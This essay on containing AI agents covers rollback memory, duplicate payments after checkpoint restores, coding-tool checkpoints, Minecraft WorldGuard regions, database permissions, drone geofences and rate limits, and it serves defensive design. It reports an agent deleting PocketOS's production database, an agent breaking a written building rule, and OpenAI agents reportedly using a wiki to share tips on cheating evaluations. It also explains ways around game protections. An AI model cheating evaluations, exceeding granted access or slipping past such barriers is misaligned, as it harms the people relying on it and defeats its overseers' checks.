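Keeping a note through a rollback creates a new risk, because the note may describe things the rollback has undone. An agent returned to a point before it picked up a key might read in its note that it has the key. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, tried to prevent this by restricting the note's contents. Their agent's memory holds the goal, general knowledge about the environment, a history of what earlier attempts achieved, and an analysis of why the latest one failed. It leaves out the current state, which the agent takes from the restored checkpoint. After a rollback, the memory can therefore still include "This door needs a key" but should not include "I have the key."

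The same model that runs the agent also acts as a reviewer, which decides whether to roll back. The agent can ask for a review, but it can't order a rollback. Otherwise the next review comes after L steps, where

L = Lmin + (1 − ρ)(Lmax − Lmin)

and ρ is the reviewer's estimate of urgency, from 0 to 1. With the default limits of 4 and 8, a run of middling urgency (ρ = 0.5) gets its next review after six steps. If the reviewer decides on a rollback, the model looks for the latest checkpoint that is free of the problem, so that the agent keeps as much good work as possible.

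Yu and colleagues tested the method on household chores in a text-based world (ALFWorld), simulated science experiments (ScienceWorld) and questions that require tools such as web search (GAIA). Averaged over the three benchmarks, it beat the best rival method by 3.09 percentage points with the model Qwen3-14B, 6.57 with DeepSeek-V3 and 3.04 with Qwen3.8-27B. It lost only on GAIA with Qwen3.8-27B, where it scored 50.66% and Reflexion, which gives the agent written lessons but restores nothing, scored 52.63%. Yu and colleagues attribute the loss partly to a limit of 24 steps, which left little room for a second attempt.

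The separate effects of rollback and the lesson are clearest on ScienceWorld with DeepSeek-V3, where a plain agent succeeded 67.89% of the time. Rollback without the lesson raised this to 69.37%, the lesson without rollback to 70.48%, and the two together to 76.75%. The full method rolled back slightly less than once per task on average and made about ten extra model calls. GA-Rollback, an earlier method, rolled back about three times per task and succeeded only 53.51% of the time, well below the plain agent. More rollback evidently doesn't always help, because going back too far or too often discards good work.

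### Finishing tasks and protecting other people

In all of these tests, the agent worked alone in its environment, so a rollback couldn't erase anyone else's later work and a mistake couldn't mislead another user. The results are therefore evidence that rollback helps agents finish tasks. There is much less evidence on whether it protects other people.

STRATUS has the most protective aim of the three because its severity measure concerns a service that customers use. But its main result, the share of faults it repaired, doesn't measure how much worse the service became during failed attempts.

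Some of MettleBench's requirements directly concern other people's work. Of the 640 requirements, 160 concern data integrity and 110 concern preserving evidence. In one assignment, the agent must remove leaked passwords from a project's history and also recover work that colleagues lost when someone deleted their branches. If it removes the passwords first, it permanently destroys that work. However, the published scores combine these requirements with all the others. The colleagues are also fictional, so nobody else is editing the project when the agent rolls it back.

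Protecting data can even lower a completion score. In one MettleBench run, the safety model stopped the agent from rewriting a reference file that the agent had been instructed to leave alone. The block was sensible, and in a shared environment it might have saved someone's data. Yet the review strategy had by far the lowest score with GPT-5.4, and the score doesn't show how many of the blocked actions would have done harm. A test of protection would need to include other users who keep working while the agent acts, and to count what they lose to both the mistake and the rollback.

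### Checkpoints in coding tools

Coding agents already offer rollback. Many build it on git, a program that saves successive versions of a project. These tools keep the agent's snapshots in a separate hidden store, called a shadow repository, so that they stay out of the project's own history.

Cline, a coding agent that runs inside a code editor, saves a snapshot to its shadow repository after every edit or command. Cline's *Checkpoints* makes much the same case for checking afterwards as GoEX did, arguing that users can let the agent work without approving each step because "the cost of a mistake drops to nearly zero". This is plausible for mistakes in the project's files, but the snapshots don't cover changes a command makes elsewhere.

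Other makers leave the feature off by default. Hermes Agent does so because most users never roll back and the snapshots take up a lot of space over time, according to Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback*. Docker Agent's snapshots are also off by default. According to Docker's *Snapshots*, they do nothing outside a git worktree, which is a folder of files under git's control. An agent that tidies an ordinary folder of documents would therefore have no snapshots, even with the feature on.

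Claude Code and Replit save checkpoints automatically but restore different things. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's checkpoints cover only changes that the agent makes with its file-editing tools. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* describes a wider snapshot that includes the database, but a rollback restores the database only if the user selects it.

| Tool | When it saves | On by default? | What a rollback leaves out |
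|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | After each edit or command | Yes | Effects outside the project's files |
| Claude Code | Before each user prompt | Yes | Changes by shell commands and most subagents; linked files |
| Replit | At milestones in the agent's work | Yes | The development database unless selected; the production database |
| Docker Agent | At the start and end of a turn | No | Files that git ignores; new files over 2 MiB |
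| Hermes Agent | Before edits and destructive commands | No | Files over 10 MB; nested repositories; work inside containers |

Claude Code's rewind feature doesn't cover shell commands, which agents use all the time. A user can rewind an edit the agent made with its editing tool, but rewinding won't restore a file the agent deleted with a shell command. It also won't undo most edits by subagents, helper agents that take on part of a task. Developers who build their own agents on Anthropic's software face a similar limit, since the checkpointing described in Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing* covers only three editing tools. Anthropic advises users to keep using git as well.

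Replit's ordinary rollback leaves out the database, which preserves whatever people have entered since the checkpoint. But if the agent has deleted customer records, the rollback restores the code but not the records. The owner has to separately restore the production database, which a live application's users depend on, to a chosen point in time.

Hermes Agent has an unusual protection for the user's own work. It records a fingerprint of each file as the agent last wrote it, and during a rollback it skips and lists any file that no longer matches. This preserves the user's later edits but also leaves the agent's mistakes in those files. If it has no fingerprints recorded, Hermes Agent does a full restore, which overwrites the user's edits too.

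The tool also lets the agent proceed when a snapshot fails, whereas a database must save its log entry before it makes a change. Proceeding without a snapshot is a reasonable convenience for a programmer with other backups. But an operator who has stopped approving edits because rollback is available would be better off if the agent stopped whenever a snapshot failed.

### How common rollback is in research

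*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, June 2026) surveys research on agents that keep memories, permissions and other records from one task to the next. It found a rollback mechanism of any sort in only 27 of 435 works, or about 6%, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. Ding and colleagues describe the survey as a map of the field and not a full census, so the figure doesn't measure how many products offer rollback.

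The count also combines rollbacks that differ greatly in difficulty. Internal-state rollback reverts something in the agent's own records, such as a stored fact. Workflow rollback compensates for a multi-step task that stopped partway, as a saga does. External-effect rollback undoes something that has already happened outside the agent, such as a payment. Ding and colleagues think 27 is almost certainly too high for external effects, where a failure to undo matters most.

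### Why a restored agent may pay twice

A restore can cause new external effects as well as fail to undo old ones. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that transfers $500 and then crashes while confirming the receipt. The software restores the agent to a checkpoint from before the transfer. This removes the transfer from the agent's memory but not from the bank's records, so the agent sends another $500.

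Banks and online shops have a standard defence against repeated requests. Each request carries a unique reference number, and the server ignores a second request with the same number. This works for ordinary programs, which resend exactly what they sent before. But a language model restored to an earlier state writes the request again and may attach a new number, which makes a repeated transfer look like a new payment. Two runs can produce different text even at the setting that makes a model's output least random.

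Zheng and colleagues tested this with a simulated bank and an agent running on the model Qwen3-32B. The agent paid twice in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. A restored agent may also hold a one-time approval that it has already used. A server that checked only whether the approval was genuine accepted it again in both attempts, while a server that kept a list of used approvals rejected it. Zheng and colleagues also found reports of related faults, including duplicate emails and repeated charges, in 12 frameworks that developers use to build agents.

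Sometimes the framework itself repeats a step, with no model involved. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested five frameworks using scripted steps in place of model calls. CrewAI repeated completed steps, contrary to its documentation. After a forced shutdown, LangGraph repeated work it had already recorded. Khan also had several processes respond to the same human approval at once. In 36 of 40 test conditions, every process carried out the approved action, so one approval could lead to several payments. Khan tested particular versions and did not estimate how often these failures happen in practice.

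Both problems call for a record of external effects that remains after the agent returns to a checkpoint. In the ACRFence design, software between the agent and its tools logs every irreversible call. After a restore, a language model compares each new call with the log. If the agent again tries to send Bob $500 under a new reference number, ACRFence returns the bank's original reply without sending the money, and the agent continues as if it had just made the payment. If the amount or recipient has changed, ACRFence blocks the call, displays the earlier one, and requires an explicit decision to start a new line of work. It also warns an agent that is about to reuse a spent approval.

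Zheng and colleagues demonstrated the problem but had not yet tested ACRFence itself. The model making the comparison might miss a duplicate, or it might block a payment the user wanted, for instance if the user owed Bob a second $500.

Khan built and tested a more mechanical safeguard for approvals. The first process to act on an approval claims it in storage that all the processes share, and the software blocks the others before they run anything. In all ten repetitions with each of two storage systems, the approved action happened exactly once.

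If the computer crashes after the agent asks the bank to pay Bob but before the bank replies, the log can't show whether the payment went through. The software should save the payment's reference number before sending the request and reuse it when retrying, so that the bank can recognise the duplicate. This prevents a second payment, but if the first one was a mistake, someone still has to ask Bob for the money back.

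## Keeping the agent out of protected regions

If the operator had never given the agent access to the bank account, nobody would have to ask Bob for the money. Likewise, if the server refuses every edit the agent attempts at the oak house, nobody has to notice a missing plank, look up what it was, or work out what the neighbour has built against it since.

A boundary is also easier to check than an intention. A reviewer deciding whether the agent should remove a plank has to know who built the wall, what the player asked for and what is behind the plank. Software can check whether the plank is on the neighbour's land by comparing its position with a few stored numbers. This needs no human attention, so an operator can apply the check to every edit, even at the pace of the Gemini team.

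Prevention has drawbacks too. Someone has to define the protected region before a mistake happens, and the protection also blocks edits the owner would have welcomed.

### How a game server tests an edit

WorldGuard is an add-on for Minecraft servers that lets administrators mark out protected regions. According to WorldGuard's *Quick Start*, each region has a unique name and is either a box or a polygon with a height. Two opposite corners define a box. If they are (x1, y1, z1) and (x2, y2, z2), with the smaller numbers first, a block at (x, y, z) is inside when

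x1 ≤ x ≤ x2, y1 ≤ y ≤ y2 and z1 ≤ z ≤ z2.

Suppose the plot for the market hall runs from x = 100 to x = 139 and the neighbour's land from x = 140 to x = 159. Both run from z = 200 to z = 229 and from height 50 to height 120. The agent lays its foundation one block too far in the x direction and tries to replace the plank at (140, 64, 210), which is inside the neighbour's region. The server checks whether the agent's account may build there. A new region blocks everyone except the owners and members that the administrator adds to it. The agent's account is neither an owner nor a member, so the server refuses the edit.

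Where regions overlap, a player normally needs permission in all of them. If an administrator gives the regions different priorities, the server considers only the highest-priority regions at any position. WorldGuard's *Priority and Inheritance* gives the example of a pub inside the spawn area, where new players arrive. A group called "builders" may build throughout the spawn area, and the administrator wants a separate pub group to build in the pub. With equal priorities, someone only in the pub group can't build there. If the administrator raises the pub's priority from 0 to 10, the pub group can build in the pub but the builders no longer can. To let both groups build in the pub, the administrator can make the spawn region its parent, so that the pub inherits the spawn region's members.

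Priorities can also remove protection by accident. If an administrator gives the agent a large work area with priority 10, and the protected region around the oak house inside it has priority 0, the server ignores the protected region and lets the agent take the house apart. The protected region needs the higher priority.

If each house gets its own protected region, any building that nobody thought to mark is left unprotected. The agent can still demolish a shed that the neighbour put up yesterday outside the marked land. It is safer to close the whole world to edits and open only the agent's plot. GameServerKings' *Minecraft Grief Protection and Rollback* (2026) explains how to do this with a single command, which stops both people and agents from building on unclaimed land. Every player then needs a plot, and WorldGuard can let players claim their own. WorldGuard's *Configuration* gives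 the default limits as seven regions per player and 30,000 blocks per region, about the volume of a cube 31 blocks to a side.

### Spawn protection and its exceptions

Minecraft has one built-in protected region, a square around the point where new players arrive. Only players with administrative powers, called ops, can place or break blocks there. Ronlab wiki's *Spawn protection* gives the length of each side as 2r + 1 blocks, where r is a server setting. The default of 16 protects 33 by 33 blocks, and 0 turns the protection off.

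Spawn protection also turns off when the server has no ops. GameServerKings points out that otherwise nobody could build in the square, but the rule surprises people who set up a new server and find that the protection does nothing. Removing the last op for safety would open the square to everyone, including the agent.

According to GameServerKings, even the lowest level of op can edit inside the spawn protection square. WorldGuard also gives ops all of its permissions by default, including permission to bypass regions. Operators may still be tempted to make the agent an op, because Minecraft normally reserves its fastest building commands, such as those Andrzejewski's agent used, for ops.

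Whether WorldGuard protects a region from an agent also depends on how the agent connects to the server. An agent that joins through Mineflayer is an ordinary player, and WorldGuard checks its edits like any other player's. Some game modifications act through a "fake player", a made-up account with a name in square brackets. WorldGuard lets fake players bypass all protection by default, because it can't determine whom they are acting for and many modifications would otherwise stop working. An administrator should turn this exception off before installing an agent that uses a fake player.

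### Why the server should do the checking

A rule in the agent's instructions that the oak house is off limits works only if the agent knows where the house is and correctly works out which blocks each command will change. Andrzejewski's agent broke a written rule like this in early trials.

The harness is a better place for the rule, but it may not be able to determine which positions a program will change. With a program like the Gemini agents' mining orders, the positions depend on where the player is standing and where the ore is, so they can't be read from the program's text. The server handles each block separately and has its exact position, so it can refuse one edit and allow the next.

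Without a technical barrier, people have to rely on agreements. Minecraft Education, the school version of the game, has a programmable robot, also called an agent. In the forum thread *why agent can break bedrock commndblock and Barrier*, a user complained that the robot could destroy blocks that are meant to be indestructible. One reply suggested setting ground rules before playing and putting important blocks in well-marked places. Such rules may work in a classroom where everyone knows each other, but they are little help when a stranger's agent is working nearby and the player is offline.

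An administrator should also test the protection. WorldGuard's *Common Questions* explains that another add-on can allow an edit that WorldGuard has just blocked, and the player still receives the message that building is forbidden. The wall would then have changed, but an agent reading that message would conclude that its edit had failed and perhaps try again somewhere else. WorldGuard has a command that simulates breaking a block as a chosen player and lists which add-ons blocked or allowed it. An administrator can run it on the neighbour's wall under the agent's name in a few seconds.

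### Harm that starts outside the boundary

The oak house can burn down even if the server blocks every edit inside it. If the agent pours lava on its own plot, which is allowed, the lava then flows next door without anyone placing another block.

Spawn protection is weak against this kind of harm because it mainly restricts what players do directly. The Ronlab wiki lists pistons, dispensers, explosives and creatures as ways around it. A player standing outside the protected square can use a piston, a block that pushes other blocks, to move blocks inside it. Mojang, the game's developer, closed a report of this as invalid. *Non-player entities can interact with blocks within spawn protection*, a similar report from Avoma, shows that an exploding creature can change blocks in the square. Mojang has confirmed this second report but has not resolved it.

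WorldGuard handles many of these cases by treating blocks like players. *What's Protected?* explains that a block counts as a member of whatever region it is in, so a piston inside the neighbour's house can move the neighbour's blocks, but one on the agent's plot can't. WorldGuard also tries to trace an event to its origin. If gravel falls into a region from above, it checks where the gravel started and blocks the fall if that was outside the region.

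Flowing liquids are an exception. WorldGuard doesn't stop water or lava from crossing a boundary unless an administrator turns on two separate settings. These are off by default because liquids and fire change blocks so often that checking each change could slow down a busy server. The region setting that stops fire from spreading also depends on one of these settings, according to WorldGuard's *Region Flags*. If an administrator protects the oak house with the defaults, lava that the agent places outside the region can still flow into it.

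The alternative is to surround the region with a margin where the agent may build but may not use anything that spreads. On flat ground in the ordinary Minecraft world, water flows seven blocks from its source and lava flows three. A ban on liquids within eight blocks of the house would therefore stop most accidents, though liquids travel further downhill. Some servers already do something similar. NAPMC's *Other Mechanics* describes a no-build square extending 100 blocks from spawn in each direction, and a ban near spawn on hazards such as TNT, lava and fire-starting tools.

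An agent can harm a neighbour without editing anything inside the protected region. It could, for example, build a stone wall right around the neighbour's land, so that the neighbour can't get out of the front door without digging. Every block of the wall would be outside the region, so a check based only on position would allow it.

### Directories, database roles and access tokens

In other software, a region is a set of files, records or operations. The simplest case is a folder. An operator can give the agent its own account on a computer and let that account write only to one project folder. The operating system should enforce this limit, because a harness that checks only the first word of a file's address would let the agent out of the folder. The address "project/../payroll" begins with the project folder but leads to the payroll folder next to it, since the two dots mean "go up one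 level".

Databases use roles, named sets of permissions. The role for an agent that takes hotel bookings might let it add rows to the bookings table and read the customers table, but not change or delete customer records. Online services use access tokens, strings of characters that a program presents instead of a password. A token's scope lists what it allows, so a token for an email account might permit reading but not sending. Roles and scopes can be more precise than a box in Minecraft because they restrict the type of action as well as the place.

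Like the piston at the edge of the region, a permitted edit here can affect things the agent isn't allowed to change. An agent with permission to correct prices on a shop's website could cause wrong invoices if the billing program reads prices from the same table. A database may also have a rule that deleting one record deletes the records that refer to it. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, such a rule can remove rows from a table that the agent's role has no permission to change.

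Scripts can give the agent a more serious way into protected regions. Suppose the project folder contains a nightly backup script that runs under an administrator's account. The agent is allowed to edit everything in the folder, so it fixes what looks like a bug in the script. That night, the agent's code runs with the administrator's powers and can delete files anywhere on the computer. The operator should therefore extend the protected region to any file that a more powerful account will run, even if the file is in the agent's own folder.

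Tokens most often fail because they are too broad. A service may offer only one type of token, which allows everything, or a developer may create a broad token to save time. The agent can then do far more than its task requires. One agent with such a token deleted the production database of the software company PocketOS.

If an agent works for several people through one account with access to everybody's property, a player who has no rights to the oak house can ask the agent to alter it. Setting permissions separately for each request solves this. Wikipedia's bot policy similarly recommends that a bot which takes instructions from other editors make its edits through the account of whoever gave the instruction.

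Wikipedia also shows the difference between a barrier and a request. Its protection policy closes certain pages to some or all ordinary editors to prevent vandalism and disputes, and the software rejects their edits. Editors can also ask bots to leave a page alone by adding a template, a piece of text that works only if the bot's programmer has written code to look for it. A careful operator would make an agent obey the template, but other editors can't count on that.

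### Geofences and stopping distance

A Minecraft server knows the exact position of every block and can refuse an edit before it happens. A drone knows its position only approximately and needs time to stop. If it starts braking at the edge of a forbidden area, it will end up inside. A geofence for a moving machine therefore needs a margin of roughly

e + v·t + v²/(2a)

where e is the error in the measured position, v is the speed towards the boundary, t is the reaction time before braking starts, and a is the rate of braking. The machine covers a distance of v·t before it begins to slow down. Braking from speed v then takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, which gives the last term.

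*Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), an ASSURE study sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), provides a realistic speed. Most of the drones that researchers tracked near a temporarily restricted site in Indianapolis flew at less than 30 miles per hour, or 13.4 metres per second. The other values in the table are illustrative.

| Machine | e | v | t | a | Margin |
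|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone at 30 mph | 5 m | 13.4 m/s | 1 s | 4 m/s² | 41 m |
| Drone at 60 mph | 5 m | 26.8 m/s | 1 s | 4 m/s² | 122 m |
| Warehouse robot | 0.1 m | 1.5 m/s | 0.5 s | 1 m/s² | 2 m |

Doubling the drone's speed triples the margin, because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed. A designer who can't spare 122 metres can make the drone slow down as it approaches. With the same error, reaction time and braking, a drone 20 metres from the boundary can still stop in time at speeds up to about 7.7 metres per second, or 17 miles per hour. The formula leaves out wind, which can push a drone farther while it brakes, and it fails if the position signal is lost or false.

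### DJI's change from barriers to warnings

DJI, a Chinese company that makes most consumer drones, introduced geofencing in 2013. According to Fortune (2015), the drone compared its GPS position with a map of no-fly zones, warned the pilot through an app when it came near one, and would not fly into it. Pilots with verified accounts could unlock some of the zones.

On 13 January 2025, DJI replaced its enforced no-fly zones in the United States with "Enhanced Warning Zones". The app still alerts a pilot who flies near restricted airspace, but the drone no longer blocks the flight. DJI (2025) argued that drone rules had been sparse in 2013 and had since matured, and that the operator is responsible for the flight. Most drones must now also broadcast their identity under a system called Remote ID, which makes it easier for the authorities to catch offenders.

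In a reply to critics, DJI added that a pilot could get instant permission from the FAA to fly near an airport and still have to wait for DJI staff to unlock the drone by hand, which delayed rescue services as well as businesses. DJI's map also didn't always match the FAA's. These problems are better reasons to fix the map and speed up unlocking than to remove the barrier. DJI also wrote that the system had always been for education rather than enforcement, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that it stopped drones from taking off.

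Critics expected more dangerous flights. In Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*, Brendan Schulman, a drone lawyer who used to run DJI's policy work, worried about pilots who know little about airspace restrictions. The article also noted that pilots can switch off Remote ID on drones weighing less than 250 grams, and that one of these had just damaged an aircraft fighting the Los Angeles wildfires. That collision happened before the update, so it is stronger evidence that the old geofence was unreliable than that removing it is dangerous.

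RNT Foundation's *DJI removes drone geofencing in U.S. endangering us all* (2025) objects to a side effect of the removal. Security teams had been protecting places by broadcasting false GPS signals that made DJI drones behave as though they were at an airport and refuse to fly. This no longer works without the enforced zones. False signals can also defeat geofencing, by making a forbidden place look like a permitted one.

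ASSURE predicted that the change would probably lead to more incursions at airports and other protected sites, but its researchers had finished collecting data before the update and could not measure the effect. They had also recorded drones near restricted sites under the old system, including two inside the temporary Indianapolis zone. They suspected that at least one of those two belonged to the police. DJI reported no evidence of greater risk in the European countries that had switched a year earlier, but it has an obvious interest in that conclusion.

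DJI went further in November 2025, when it began to convert its remaining no-fly zones worldwide and announced plans to end its unlocking service in early 2026 (DJI, 2025). The US government has relied on law and punishment. The FAA reported that in 2025 it fined drone operators and suspended or revoked licences for flights near sporting events and emergencies, among others (FAA, 2026). In May 2026 it proposed a process for owners of sensitive sites to request legal restrictions on drones overhead (FAA, *Restricting Drones Near Critical Infrastructure Sites*, 2026). We can't tell from this whether incursions have risen, because the number of fines depends on how hard the agency looks as well as on how many pilots break the rules.

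Users can also get around a barrier in an app by running an altered copy of the app. Seyfferth (2026) reports in *DJI warnt vor einer Raubkopie seiner Drohnen-App, die Flugverbote aushebelt* that DJI warned in October 2026 of a pirated copy of its drone app that lets drones take off in restricted zones and turns off their identification. A game server or database avoids this problem because its owner, not the visitor, runs the software that does the checking.

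DJI's case for warnings assumes that the pilot understands them and could lose money or a licence by ignoring them. Fines can't deter an agent, although they may make its operator more careful. DJI's complaint about slow unlocking does apply to agents, because people who have to wait for permissions will be tempted to give the agent more than it needs. The neighbour should be able to add the agent to the oak house's region for an hour to have the roof repaired, and remove it afterwards, without waiting for an administrator.

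## Limiting how fast the agent may edit

During the hour when the agent is allowed to repair the neighbour's roof, the protected region doesn't stop it from editing the house. If the agent misunderstands the job and starts taking down the walls, the damage depends on how fast it works and how soon somebody looks. Without a limit, it could remove the whole house with one command, but with a limit of ten blocks a minute, it could remove at most 50 blocks in five minutes.

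A rate limit gives people more time to notice an agent's mistakes and correct them. A slow agent may make as many mistakes per hundred edits as a fast one, but it makes fewer before somebody notices. A rate limit also helps with mistakes nobody predicted, whereas an administrator setting up a protected region has to know in advance which house to protect. Undoing mistakes is easier too, because there are fewer edits to reverse and other players have had less to build on.

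### Wikipedia's speed limit for bots

Wikipedia has long limited the speed of automated editing. Its bots are programs that edit without a person deciding on each change. Most do simple, repetitive work, such as replacing one category name with another, but a faulty one can still damage hundreds of pages.

Under Wikipedia's bot policy, as of May 2024, operators should run bots at "a rate that permits review of their edits when necessary", except for the most urgent tasks. By convention, a bot makes no more than twenty edits a minute unless it has explicit approval to go faster. Less urgent work, such as renaming a category, should go more slowly than removing vandalism, which misleads readers until somebody removes it. Operators must repair any damage their bots cause, which is a good reason to stay below the maximum.

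Approved bots can receive a flag that hides their edits from the list of recent changes by default. Bots without the flag should edit more slowly because their edits appear in the lists editors use to watch pages, and a fast bot could bury everyone else's changes. The flag keeps those lists readable, but it also means fewer people see what the bot does.

In a 2008 discussion on Wikipedia's bot policy talk page (*Bot policy/Archive 23*), an editor complained of checking a list of watched pages and finding that a faulty bot had made nearly 1,000 edits in two hours. The editor proposed limiting new bots to five edits a minute for their first 1,000 edits. The faulty bot had averaged about eight a minute, well under the norm of twenty. The proposed limit would still have allowed 600 edits in those two hours.

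Another editor, Carl, replied that new bots usually had a trial of 50 or 100 edits and then stopped. Such a cap protects a first run better, because the damage can't exceed 100 edits even if nobody checks until the next day.

Carl also argued that after the trial, the main reason to limit speed was to spare the servers, since automated tools could undo a faulty bot's edits very quickly. But a quick undo doesn't help anyone who has already relied on a faulty page. Some jobs benefit from being finished fast, and Carl gave the example of moving pages between categories. At twenty edits a minute, moving 3,000 pages takes two and a half hours, during which readers find some pages under the old name and the rest under the new one.

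### Server load and time for review

A limit that protects the servers can differ greatly from one that leaves time for review. In *RFC*, Vituzzu (2016) asked developers at Wikimedia, which hosts Wikipedia, to update or remove a limit of five edits a minute that dated from 2007. Vituzzu argued that the servers had become much faster and that bots now used a setting called maxlag. With this setting, a server rejects a bot's request when copies of the database have fallen too far behind, typically by five seconds.

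A developer called Xqt replied that the delay between edits also gave people a chance to review them when a bot malfunctioned disastrously. Xqt closed the request as invalid, saying it was not a matter for Pywikibot, a widely used program for running bots. Xqt later agreed that maxlag and a related signal would be enough technically, and added that Pywikibot's delay supported the local and global bot policies.

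Maxlag lets bots work faster when the servers are quiet. Few editors are probably awake at those hours, so a bot limited only by maxlag might edit fastest when the fewest people are watching. One morning, bots following maxlag could edit Wikidata, Wikimedia's shared database of facts, only about half the time, according to a user on Wikimedia Phabricator, the developers' discussion site. At the default speed of one edit a second, that still averages 30 edits a minute.

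Some sites use a single rate limit both to limit the damage bots can do and to reduce the load on the server. WikiTree, a family history website, allows bots one change a minute for these two reasons.

A limit on edits also doesn't restrict reading, which can overload a server. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that OpenAI's agents made millions of automated requests to Wikimedia's sites, which may have contributed to a partial outage of one service in May 2026.

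### The token bucket

Programmers often enforce a rate limit with a token bucket, which is a running count of how many edits the agent may make at that moment. The bucket holds at most b tokens and gains r tokens a minute. Each edit uses one token, and the agent has to wait when the bucket is empty. An agent that plans for several minutes can then place 30 blocks at once if the bucket holds at least 30 tokens.

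The bucket also limits the damage an agent can do before anyone notices. Suppose the agent starts making harmful edits and the detection delay is d minutes. The bucket holds at most b tokens at the start and gains at most r·d more during the delay. Since each edit uses one token, the agent can make at most

b + r·d

edits before somebody notices. If it then takes five minutes to find the person who can stop the agent, those minutes add another 5r.

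With a limit of 20 edits a minute and a detection delay of 30 minutes, the agent can make 600 edits plus the initial burst, or 650 in total if the bucket holds 50 tokens. The next table uses the same bucket size.

| Detection delay | Most edits at 20 a minute | Most edits at 1 a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 23 minutes | 510 | 73 |
| 30 minutes | 650 | 80 |
| 8 hours | 9,650 | 530 |

The shortest delay comes from a real incident. On 5 March 2026, Wikimedia staff reviewing user-written code accidentally activated a malicious script. It was active for 23 minutes, according to a Wikimedia statement quoted in MalwareTips' *Wikipedia hit by self-propagating JavaScript worm that vandalized pages* (2026). Staff were already examining the code, so an agent that goes wrong overnight could easily run for longer.

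An operator can also start from the number of bad edits they are willing to repair, N, and work out the fastest safe rate:

r = (N − b)/d

If N is 100, the bucket holds 10 tokens and somebody checks every 30 minutes, the agent can make three edits a minute. A market hall of 2,000 blocks would then take about 11 hours. If nobody checks for eight hours, the limit falls to about one edit every five minutes, and the hall takes a week. Halving the time between checks doubles the safe rate, so an operator who finds the agent too slow can check more often rather than exceed the safe rate.

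A Wikipedia bot trial works like a bucket that never refills on its own. With b = 50 and r = 0, the bot makes 50 edits and stops until somebody approves more, so the detection delay doesn't affect the maximum damage.

### When reviewers fall behind

The bound assumes a known detection delay, but the delay can grow if the agent edits faster than people can check. Suppose the agent makes r edits a minute and reviewers check c of them a minute, in order. If r is greater than c, after t minutes (r − c)·t edits are waiting for review.

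If an agent makes 20 edits a minute and a reviewer spends 15 seconds on each, the backlog grows by 16 edits a minute. After an hour, 960 edits are waiting, and the reviewer will need another four hours to reach the latest one. By the end of an eight-hour day, the wait has grown to 32 hours. To keep the delay steady, the operator has to slow the agent to four edits a minute or find four more reviewers.

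Reviewers often need to check only a sample of an ordinary bot's edits. The bot repeats the same error wherever the same conditions occur, so finding one bad edit can lead a reviewer to hundreds more. An agent built on a language model decides each edit separately, so a run of good edits is weaker evidence that the next will be good. If one edit in a hundred is bad, a reviewer who checks four random edits a minute will take about 25 minutes on average to find a bad one. By then, an agent making twenty edits a minute will have made 500.

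A small wiki had this problem in 2026. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that agents run by OpenAI spent about two months using DseWiki, a largely dormant site about programming, to exchange tips on cheating in their evaluations, and made more than 15,000 edits. According to Business Today (2026), activity rose to thousands of edits within a week in June. The site's moderator spent part of every evening for six weeks deleting pages one by one, at one stage about 100 a day.

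Together, the agents averaged about 250 edits a day, or one every six minutes. Wikipedia's norm would have allowed a single bot 28,800 a day. DseWiki's moderator could have kept up only if all the agents combined had been limited to about 100 a day. A site therefore can't safely use Wikipedia's norm unless it has a similar supply of reviewers.

### Counting what changes

Counting edits works fairly well on Wikipedia because an edit normally changes one page. An agent's tool calls vary much more in size. The fill command available to Andrzejewski's agent could change 32,768 blocks at once, so a limit of twenty calls a minute would have allowed it to change more than 650,000 blocks a minute. The Gemini team ran fewer than two programs a minute, but each program could mine a whole patch of ground. Limiting the number of calls also can't prevent a coding agent from deleting a database with one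 call, as happened at PocketOS.

Some services count certain types of request more heavily than others toward a rate limit. GitHub, a code-hosting service, counts most requests that read data as one point and most that change it as five, according to its *Rate limits for the REST API*. This helps protect the servers, but it is a poor measure of harm because most deletions count as five points, the same as most additions.

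GitHub has a separate limit on creating content. According to GitHub's *Rate limits and query limits for the GraphQL API*, users can generally make no more than 80 such requests a minute and 500 an hour. An agent working at full speed would reach the hourly limit in just over six minutes. The limit covers GitHub's website as well as its programming interfaces, so an agent can't get around it by switching to a browser.

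A better limit for shared environments depends on the size of each change. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a textbook chapter on computer networks, describes a bucket from which sending a packet of size S removes S tokens. A Minecraft server could remove one token for each block changed. With a full bucket of 500 tokens and a refill rate of twenty a minute, the server would reject the 32,768-block fill because the bucket could never hold enough tokens. The agent could split the job into smaller fills, which would take about 27 hours in total. A market hall of 2,000 blocks would take 75 minutes.

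The software has to check how large a change is before making it permanent. A database can run a deletion inside a transaction, count the affected rows, and cancel it if there are too many. On a Minecraft server, where nobody can predict how many blocks a mining program will break, the server can deduct tokens for each block as the program reaches it and stop the program when the tokens run out.

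The number of blocks an edit changes is only a rough guide to the harm it does. Removing a single plank can release the lava behind it, and breaking a neighbour's chest counts as one block whether the chest is empty or full of diamonds. An operator could deduct 100 tokens for breaking a chest, but would have to decide in advance which things are valuable.

Deletions should have their own limit. Suppose an agent adds 600 customer records an hour and occasionally removes a duplicate. If the operator sets a single limit of 600 changes an hour, the agent could use all of it for deletions. With a separate limit of ten deletions an hour, the agent can do its normal work but can't quickly empty the table. Overwriting has to count as deletion too, or the agent could replace every customer's address with a blank.

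### Amazon's outage and the minimum that must remain

An operator can also set a minimum amount that must always remain. Amazon added one after an outage of S3, the storage service that many other companies' websites depend on.

Amazon Web Services' *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017) describes how an incorrectly entered command disrupted S3 for more than four hours. On 28 February 2017, staff were investigating a slow billing system. At 9:37 am, an employee ran a command meant to remove a few servers but entered one of the inputs incorrectly, and the command removed many more. Some of these supported the index, which records where every stored object is, and others supported the system that allocates space for new objects. Both systems needed a full restart, and S3 couldn't serve requests in the meantime. It returned to normal at 1:54 pm.

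The outage caused problems for services such as Slack and Trello (King, 2017, *Here's Why Amazon's Cloud Suffered a Meltdown This Week*). For the first two hours, Amazon's staff also couldn't update the page showing the status of each service, because the tool for updating it relied on S3.

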